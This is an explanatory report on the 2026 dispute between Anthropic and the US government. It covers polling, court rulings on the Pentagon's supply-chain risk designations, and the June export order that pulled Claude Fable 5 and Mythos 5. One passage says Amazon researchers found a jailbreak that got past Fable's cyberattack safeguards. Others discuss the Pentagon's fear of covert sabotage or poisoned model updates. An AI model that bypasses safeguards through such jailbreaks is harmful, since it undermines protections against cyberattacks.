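Two weeks later, Change Research found a very wide partisan gap. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The firm said in its summary that support for Anthropic held "across party lines", but its Republican figures contradict this. Voters from military families leaned towards Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

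By then Trump had publicly attacked Anthropic, which probably changed some Republicans' views. But the two polls also used different questions, and people asked to choose between Anthropic and a named member of Trump's cabinet are more likely to answer as party supporters.

### How the wording moves the numbers

Change Research also asked, without giving details of the dispute, what should happen when an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. In response, 42% wanted the company to decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology. Support for the military's side was 14 points higher in the question about Hegseth, while support for the company's side was only 5 points higher. Part of the reason may be that the question about Hegseth offered no compromise option. Its description of the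 dispute could also have pushed people in either direction, because it put both sides in a good light, presenting Anthropic's rules as a way "to prevent misuse" and Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defence.

The question from Americans for Responsible Innovation has a different problem, because none of its answers matches what the government did. A ban on doing business anywhere in the United States would go much further than the designation did, so the 16% who chose it is a poor measure of support for the designation. Respondents also could not choose the remedy both sides in court accept, which is for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. "Negotiate limits or safeguards" was an easy choice for anyone without a strong view.

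The question came seventh, after six about machines that kill without human approval, government tracking of citizens, and whether people trust the government with surveillance tools. Anyone who answered in that order had spent several minutes thinking about the dangers Anthropic had warned of before reaching it.

The survey's sponsor had a stake in the results. Its president, Brad Carson, had signed the letter asking Congress to investigate the designation, as Rocco (2026) disclosed in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*. The press release led with the 75% who want human judgement in decisions to kill and the 76% who worry about AI surveillance, and left out the less impressive 41%. But the group published its full questions and results, so readers can check them.

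In Demand Progress's polling, 53% opposed compelling companies to provide "unrestricted" access for military operations, while 66% opposed it for analysing Americans' personal data, including 52% of Republicans. Surveillance at home seems to worry people more than military use does. However, "unrestricted" access sounds broader than what the Pentagon's clause required, since the clause still limited it to lawful uses.

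Of the five polls, the Team Lewis poll is the most awkward for Anthropic's supporters. Respondents approved of the designation by two to one, and it is the only poll with published figures for and against the designation itself. ITIF's memo reports that 30% were unsure about such designations, but not how the other 70% divided. In the Team Lewis poll, 38% also thought that restricting the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's AI would improve military readiness, while 14% thought it would weaken readiness.

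Robbins does not give the exact question, and someone who had never heard of the dispute might reasonably approve of the label "supply-chain risk" because it sounds like the finding of a technical inspection. But 61% of the same respondents wanted AI developers to have at least a limited say in how the armed forces use the technology, and only 24% would leave such decisions to government alone. 56% also worried at least somewhat that the case could discourage companies from speaking up about dangerous military uses. The result on the label is some evidence that Anthropic's lead depends on how pollsters describe the penalty, but it does not deserve much more weight until somebody repeats the question and publishes the wording.

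Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered, so a single survey can produce headlines for or against one. The clearest example comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that supports regulation. For AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred the ban and 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, only 21% of the same voters preferred the ban, while 66% preferred the safety measures.

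A famous name does not always have such an effect. In June the polling company Verasight told half its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told the other half that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. This is the only randomised test of a name in these polls, and it is a reason for some caution about attributing the Republican result in March to Hegseth's name. However, a modest overall change can hide larger, opposite shifts in the two parties.

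### The export order

The Sanders experiment was part of Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which also came closest to measuring public opinion on the export order. Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while the order was in force. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation.

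Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) presented this as two-to-one trust in the government. That ratio is accurate, but it covers fewer than half the respondents, and people can trust one side more without supporting what it did. The survey had no questions about whether people approved of the order or thought a licence requirement for foreign users was a sensible response to a jailbreak.

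More people gave an opinion when the question was more general. In safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% would give the government the final say and 15% would give it to the companies. In a Verasight question with no "not sure" option, 81% supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". That condition makes the question easy to agree with, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Claude Fable 5 posed a serious risk.

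AIPI polled people about export controls, but not about the ones on Anthropic. On 10 and 11 June, just before the company announced the order, 64% of respondents supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. A week later, AIPI surveyed 1,023 likely voters for *Export Control Toplines* (2026). They prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies over faster innovation by 67% to 21%, and between 60% and 66% backed each of three bills on chip exports.

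Supporters of the June order could cite these results as evidence that the public favours export controls in general. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, including those on Anthropic's staff, and someone who wants to keep AI from the Chinese army may see no reason to keep it from a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

### Wanting regulation but siding with a company

Polls this year found strong support for regulating AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April, and 75% wanted more regulation. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters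 see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

By autumn, many people also wanted AI development to slow down. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half felt the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The public therefore gives less weight to the arguments that industry groups and China hawks rely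 on than to those of safety advocates.

A public keen on regulation preferred Anthropic to the government in March, and the simplest explanation is that Anthropic was the side asking for limits. The Pentagon was demanding a contract without Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare, while ITIF reported that 79% of adults wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In June, when the government wanted to restrict a model that Anthropic wanted to sell, more people sided with the government than with Anthropic.

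Young adults fit this explanation fairly well. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, people born between 1997 and 2008 opposed using AI to select military targets by 69% to 24%, compared with 51% to 36% among all adults. They also opposed the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes, on which adults as a whole were evenly split. But in Verasight's survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to give the government the final say in safety disputes, at 58%. They led partly because fewer of them were unsure, but any general suspicion of government they had about military AI clearly did not carry over to safety disputes.

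Republicans took Hegseth's side by a wide margin, even though they were as likely as Democrats to want a human to make the final decision on lethal force (81% in each party) and most of them think AI is moving too fast. Loyalty to the administration or deference to the military apparently mattered more to them than restraint.

Distrust explains some of the rest. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 61% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them. People hardly trust companies more. In a Verasight poll, 43% thought the regulations that AI companies propose mainly serve the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well in September. ITIF's respondents preferred an independent scientific or ethics board to either the military or AI companies for decisions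 about AI, but only 22% chose the board.

A person with these views can want binding rules for every developer and still object when a cabinet secretary punishes one of them. Nobody has tested this directly by asking the same people about both disputes.

The government's actions do not seem to have reduced public support for regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two rounds of a survey with largely the same respondents. The first ran from 17 February to 20 March, a period that included the designation, and the second began four days after Anthropic announced the export order. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. The share who thought it had done too much stayed at 8%, a figure that should have risen if many people had seen the export order as excessive regulation.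 More likely, most had not heard of the order or did not think of it as regulation.

### Why these numbers may not last

Support for banning a technology can fade, as it did with the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Pew Research Center found in March 2023 that 50% of Americans supported a government ban on the app and 22% opposed one. Support fell to 38% that autumn and 32% in the summer of 2024. In early 2025, 34% supported a ban, 32% opposed one and about a third were unsure. Republican support fell from 60% to 39% over the two years. During that time, a ban became a real prospect, and Trump, who had once tried to impose one, came out against it.

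The comparison is a reason for caution about quoting the 2026 figures as settled opinion. Pew found the decline by asking the same question repeatedly, but the polls on Anthropic were each taken once, within days of the events. Opinion might change less this time, though, because TikTok had a huge number of users with something to lose, whereas only 9% of the people Verasight asked about their recent use of AI tools had used Claude in the previous month.

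### Counting the amicus briefs

The D.C. Circuit accepted briefs from outsiders in two rounds, first on Anthropic's request to suspend the designation and then on the merits. Clearinghouse's docket shows twelve briefs for Anthropic and none for the government in the first round. In the second, it shows fifteen for Anthropic and one for the government, from AFPI.

Adding the rounds together would exaggerate the support, because all twelve of the original filers or groups returned for the second round. The three newcomers were Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, and the Faith Family Technology Network. Counting briefs is also an imprecise way to measure support, because one of the fifteen was filed for 149 former judges and another for a single law professor, Alan Rozenshtein.

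Even so, fifteen to one is lopsided, and lack of time does not explain it, since the court gave the government's supporters until 6 May, two weeks longer than Anthropic's. But people file a brief when they care enough to find a lawyer and think it might help. Those who were content with the Pentagon's decision had less reason to file, because the Justice Department was already defending it. Serving officers and Pentagon officials, who may know most about the risk, cannot easily take a public position against their own department, though former officials can. Defence contractors had a reason to stay quiet whichever side they favoured, because the Pentagon is their customer and some of them used Claude. These pressures don't all favour the same side, so the true balance of expert opinion could be much closer than fifteen to one, or nearly as lopsided.

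The range of people who submitted court filings is better evidence about the opposition than their number. They included Catholic theologians, a free-market taxpayers' group, former service secretaries and employees of Anthropic's competitors. These groups rarely take the same side, and they had different reasons for doing so here. The opposition is therefore hard to dismiss as one faction, though the filings don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

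To find that out, a pollster would have to randomly sample a defined group, such as government-contracts lawyers or published AI researchers, and ask everyone sampled the same question. None of the pollsters above did this. The open letters from AI company employees have the same weakness as the briefs, because they show who signed but not how many colleagues read the letter and declined.

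## Security judgement or punishment: what two courts found

Two courts examined the government's written reasons for excluding Anthropic. They disagreed about why the Pentagon had excluded Claude and whether the company should have had a hearing first. Judge Rita Lin in California held on 27 August 2026 that officials had punished a critic. The D.C. Circuit held on 25 September, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had acted on a genuine security risk after Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Both rulings can be in force at once because they concern different orders under different statutes.

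### The two statutes side by side

The two statutes require similar written findings before the Pentagon excludes a supplier, but they differ in whose conduct they cover and what conduct qualifies.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
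| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Court that hears a challenge | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful | Lawful, 2–1 |

An "adversary" who "subverts" a system sounds like an enemy working in secret. It is less clear whether "any person" who "manipulates" a product must intend harm, and Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit largely depended on that question.

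### The interim orders

The courts had already diverged in the spring. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending all the measures before her while the case went on. In it, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

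On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. Its ruling was four pages long, compared with Lin's 43, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active war, and found the balance favoured the government. They also agreed to hear the case quickly.

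The April order decided who should bear the risk during the lawsuit. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who was on the panel that issued it, later concluded that the designation was unlawful.

### Judge Lin's retaliation test

Lin reviewed three measures: Trump's order to all federal agencies, Hegseth's post on X, and the section 3252 designation. The government's entire rationale was in Emil Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after the first two measures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this record "slim".

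To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

- It engaged in speech that the Constitution protects.
- The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
- The speech was a substantial motive for that response.

The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have.

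The government argued that the case involved only bargaining over a contract, not speech. Lin rejected this, citing a 2018 Supreme Court decision that treated a public-sector union's bargaining over pay as speech on a matter of great public concern. She considered the limits on the state's use of AI, which Anthropic had discussed, at least as public a matter as pay. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech.

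Lin based her view of the motive on the timing and on the hostile language in Trump's and Hegseth's posts and Michael's memorandum. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's clause. They announced the penalty on social media before the formal process had begun. She thought this made little sense except as a way to make a public example of the company.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. The weaker of Lin's two reasons for disbelieving this was a filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract's terms. She took this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic the penalty. But on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth had told the company that he would designate it if it did not accept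 the clause. This is good evidence that the refusal was at least part of the cause.

Her other reason is more persuasive. The same restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised its product. Nobody in the government recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute. Amodei had also published a long essay on AI abuses in January and given an interview to the *New York Times* on 12 February, so Hegseth already had public criticism to react to when he made his threat.

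The sequence of events therefore fits either motive, but the breadth of the measures favours Lin's conclusion. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the main funders of mortgage lenders, announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and a disagreement about autonomous weapons does not explain why a housing regulator had to do so.

When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts give it more latitude over speech and balance its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this test did not apply, because ordering other companies to avoid Anthropic went well beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose even if it did apply. At the hearing, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

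### What the security case had left

Well before the July hearing, Michael dropped the claim that Anthropic might interfere with a deployed Claude. He swore on 17 March that the company was reasonably likely to alter or shut off the model, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger of model updates. Without a technical flaw specific to Claude, the government's case depended on distrust of the supplier.

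Lin thought the officials' own behaviour contradicted that distrust. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that the company was essential to national security. A government can badly need a product and still distrust its maker, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But if officials feared that Anthropic would poison its next model, it would have been odd to respond by forcing the company to keep supplying models against its will.

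She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions". Even giving the Pentagon maximum deference, she found no articulable reason to suspect that the company would secretly commit sabotage.

The Pentagon also made procedural errors. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the task, but the Pentagon had not shown that it had amended the rule. His memorandum is dated one business day after Hegseth's post. The only supporting document from before the post was a contractor's background report, dated two days after the ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Pentagon alleged.

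Thayer of AFPI objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon could remove Claude through ordinary procurement. That covers the Pentagon's own purchases but is less convincing for Claude inside other companies' products. Lin pointed to an existing rule against subcontracting with debarred firms, but the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and some versions of Claude might qualify. The government had a reasonable point about subcontractors, though Michael had not made it in his memorandum.

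### The missing hearing and the contractor boycott

Lin applied a Fifth Amendment doctrine called "stigma-plus", under which the government owes someone fair procedure if it damages their reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. In the classic case, officials posted the names of "excessive" drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had no Fifth Amendment right to a government contract, but it had lost its right to compete for federal work, and the designation had damaged its reputation by labelling it an adversary.

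The government therefore had to give the company notice and a chance to answer before it acted, unless there was real urgency. Lin found none. The Pentagon decided when to deploy any new Claude model, so it could hear from the company before acting on concerns about future versions. Secrecy did not prevent a hearing either, because the government later filed its whole administrative record on the public docket.

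Hegseth's order that military suppliers end all commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute allowed it. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but in March they had refused to agree to an injunction against the order. She treated his post as a binding order. A supplier that ignored it had reason to fear that the Pentagon would quietly decline to renew its contracts.

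Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, finding that the company had not shown he clearly lacked authority to issue the order. Anthropic had cited several procurement laws in passing, but under Supreme Court precedent a president who oversteps a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. A president with a lawful motive might therefore be able to tell every agency to drop a supplier. Lin also rejected one claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because their steps against Claude were not yet final.

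She set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that the government had complied with her March order for five months without identifying any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit's view of the risk

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would do what its users wanted, whereas Lin had looked for a reason to expect sabotage.

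Katsas began with Anthropic's own account of how it makes Claude. The company trains the model not to perform certain tasks, such as making biological or chemical weapons, and to follow a written constitution. Amodei had described this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A developer that trains a product this way has some control over how it will behave in use, even without access to it after delivery. Anthropic's evidence about access was therefore much less useful here than it had been in California.

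Katsas also cited the fact that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. He added that a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model "would perform as needed and intended".

Lin had found no sign of sabotage in similar evidence, which consisted of the refused public-health prompts and the executive's question about a military operation. Katsas did not need to find that Anthropic had interfered, because the statute covers the risk that a supplier may interfere.

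The majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because its decision involved national security assessments, according to CCIA, which had filed a brief for Anthropic. The two judges had signalled this at the hearing in May. Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

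This reasoning is a better defence of the Pentagon than Michael's memorandum was, because it does not depend on a backdoor. But the two restrictions in dispute existed only in the contract for Claude Gov, while those Katsas described as part of the model come from training. If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause, its next model could still have refused a task because of its training. The refusal to sign is relevant mainly as an indication of how the company might train later models, and a rival that accepted the clause might train similar limits into its own.

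### The majority on the Constitution

Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

That contrast leaves out the speech Lin thought most important, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position on the contract. Officials could be indifferent to Amodei's views on regulation and still resent him for taking their dispute to the press. Even so, Hegseth's ultimatum makes Katsas's account of the exclusion itself plausible.

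The majority found that the Pentagon satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then giving the company a fair chance to contest them. Anthropic says it did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, about two weeks after the notice. After the Pentagon answered Anthropic's request for reconsideration, the court combined the company's original challenge with a second petition, according to Clearinghouse. It denied both in September.

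### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, who dissented, would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of section 4713. She read it as a law against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had put its restrictions in writing and argued for them in public. CCIA reported that her dissent dealt only with the statute's meaning, so no judge on the panel endorsed the retaliation claim.

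The disagreement is largely about the words "otherwise manipulate". Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list, like this one, by looking at the specific items before it. Here those items include sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that "manipulate" also means something underhand. The majority instead read the word neutrally and concluded that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

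The majority's reading has some merit. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a supplier can extract data without hiding it. Congress also wrote "any person" where the older statute uses "an adversary", so it evidently wanted wider coverage.

Henderson's reading still fits the list better. Every developer skilfully controls the design of its product, so if that counts as manipulation, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage. The phrase "any person" is compatible with requiring a hostile act, because a disgruntled American employee can plant malicious code as easily as a foreign spy can. Bloomberg Government reported that at the May hearing Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company.

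### How both rulings can stand

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under section 4713, so Lin could not set aside the designation made under that section. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing Trump's order, Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation. Neither court has to follow the other's reading of the Constitution.

The two rulings leave Anthropic with a military ban but not a government-wide one. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it for defence work. A shipbuilder with defence contracts can still use Claude to design a ferry for a commercial customer, because Lin struck down the boycott of Anthropic's non-defence business. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again.

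Losing the section 3252 designation therefore makes little practical difference to the Pentagon while the section 4713 designation stands. Lin's ruling helped Anthropic more outside the Pentagon, where Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott would otherwise have kept away customers who had no part in the dispute.

### Where the courts truly conflict

Different statutory wording explains why Anthropic can be a risk under one law and not the other, but it does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and the reasons the D.C. Circuit reviewed came largely from a memorandum by Michael, according to Bot Mutiny. Lin found that public criticism was a substantial motive, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because of the refused contract term.

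The courts differed partly because they judged different measures. Lin considered the designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, and the excess in those two measures made the whole episode look punitive. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, the measure most closely connected to the contract. The D.C. Circuit probably has the better account of why the dispute began, which is that Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to stop using Claude. Lin probably better explains why the penalty went so far, since anger at the company's public stance seems to have helped turn a lost contract into a much wider ban.

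The courts disagree more directly about a hearing. Section 4713 allows late notice in an emergency, but a statute cannot authorise less procedure than the Constitution requires. If Lin is right that nothing was urgent, it is hard to see why the emergency exception should have applied to a designation made the same day for largely the same reasons. The majority was more willing to accept the Pentagon's wartime judgement that the matter was urgent.

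Both disputes raise the unsettled question of how far courts should defer to the government on national security. Just Security contrasted two Supreme Court decisions. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court accepted the government's security rationale for a travel ban despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which it said "seems to have been contrived". A procurement ban justified by national security has features of both cases. Lin relied on the census decision and looked for pretext, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's expertise.

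Courts have the strongest reason to defer to the Pentagon on technical and military predictions, such as how a model might fail in combat. They have less reason to defer on whether an official was angry about a newspaper interview, because judges routinely assess motive and the Pentagon has no special expertise in it.

### Rehearing and the Ninth Circuit

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in late November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, set out the statutory complaint that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The issue matters to any supplier whose software comes with restrictions.

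The Anthropic ruling may also conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own case law. On 18 August, a month earlier, the court decided a challenge by Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". As Lin described the decision, the government must give such a company notice, its unclassified reasons and a chance to reply in writing before applying the label, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. It would be strange for an American supplier to get less protection. According to Clearinghouse, Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a new decision on 19 August, probably the Hesai ruling.

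Anthropic can take some hope from the court's history. Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. But three cases are a small sample, and they are little help in estimating how often the court denies such petitions.

The full court should settle the reading of "manipulate" because it affects so many suppliers, though there are respectable reasons for caution about rehearing the case. Under the federal appellate rules, a hearing by the full court is "not favored". The government can distinguish Hesai's case because section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice, and Anthropic did get a reply to its objections. Judges may also be reluctant to reopen a procurement decision during a war, particularly when Congress could narrow the definition itself.

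Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon will not automatically have to take Claude back. The court would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April.

The government's challenge to the March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, when Lin ruled in August. Both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The government was expected to appeal the August ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That appeal would matter more than the one on hold, because a final injunction normally replaces a preliminary one. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's finding of retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about the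 motive behind decisions made on the same day. The Supreme Court would then have a stronger reason to take the case.

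## Emergency orders or standing rules: the export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two AI models off the market worldwide by sending their developer a letter. Many critics of the order accepted that the government might sometimes have to stop a released model, but objected that a cabinet secretary could do so privately, under a law written for other purposes, without stating the conditions for returning the model to sale. The department lifted the order after 18 days. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. In December Congress was still considering what rules should replace these improvised decisions.

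### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that use the model to find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was the public version and had stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

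Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic about it. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling the response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

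The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to look into it. The agency said it believed users could remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials that day, but the models stayed online. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

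The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials had wanted this result all along and used export law because it was the tool they had.

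### Two accounts of 12 June

Neither side disputes that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards, that officials wanted the model withdrawn, or that it was still on sale when the letter came. They disagree about what officials asked for and how Anthropic answered.

The next day, David Sacks gave the administration's version on X, saying that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). He added that the administration had issued the order reluctantly and that it had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. In Politico's reconstruction, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

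People close to Anthropic deny that there was any begging. They say the company got a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat, and never refused to fix anything. The two versions of the timing are fairly easy to reconcile, because the deadline would have passed at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived, which left time for long phone calls. The alleged refusal is more doubtful. Even the officials who spoke to Politico said that Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment to pull the model, a milder account than Sacks's.

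They also disagree about how serious the flaw was. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the workaround exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic shared that report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents.

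Anthropic therefore has the better evidence on what Amazon found. But the NSA's reported conclusion was about what users could do to Fable, which may go further than anything Amazon did. The government has not published that assessment, so outsiders cannot check it.

Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, the firm named in other reports, said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was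 released.

This history may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of the public version is a poor reason to take the restricted version away from vetted companies. Concern about who was on the list is a better one, and it fits the risk Lutnick named in his letter, that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

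### How the order ended

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable stayed off the market. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove said more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

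Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- Look for security risks proactively and deal with them.
- Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- Report malicious activity to the government.

The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. The commitments are vague enough that the company may struggle to tell when it has broken one. Because they also cover future models, the department has kept some influence over releases that the June order did not mention.

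Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

### Export law applied to a hosted model

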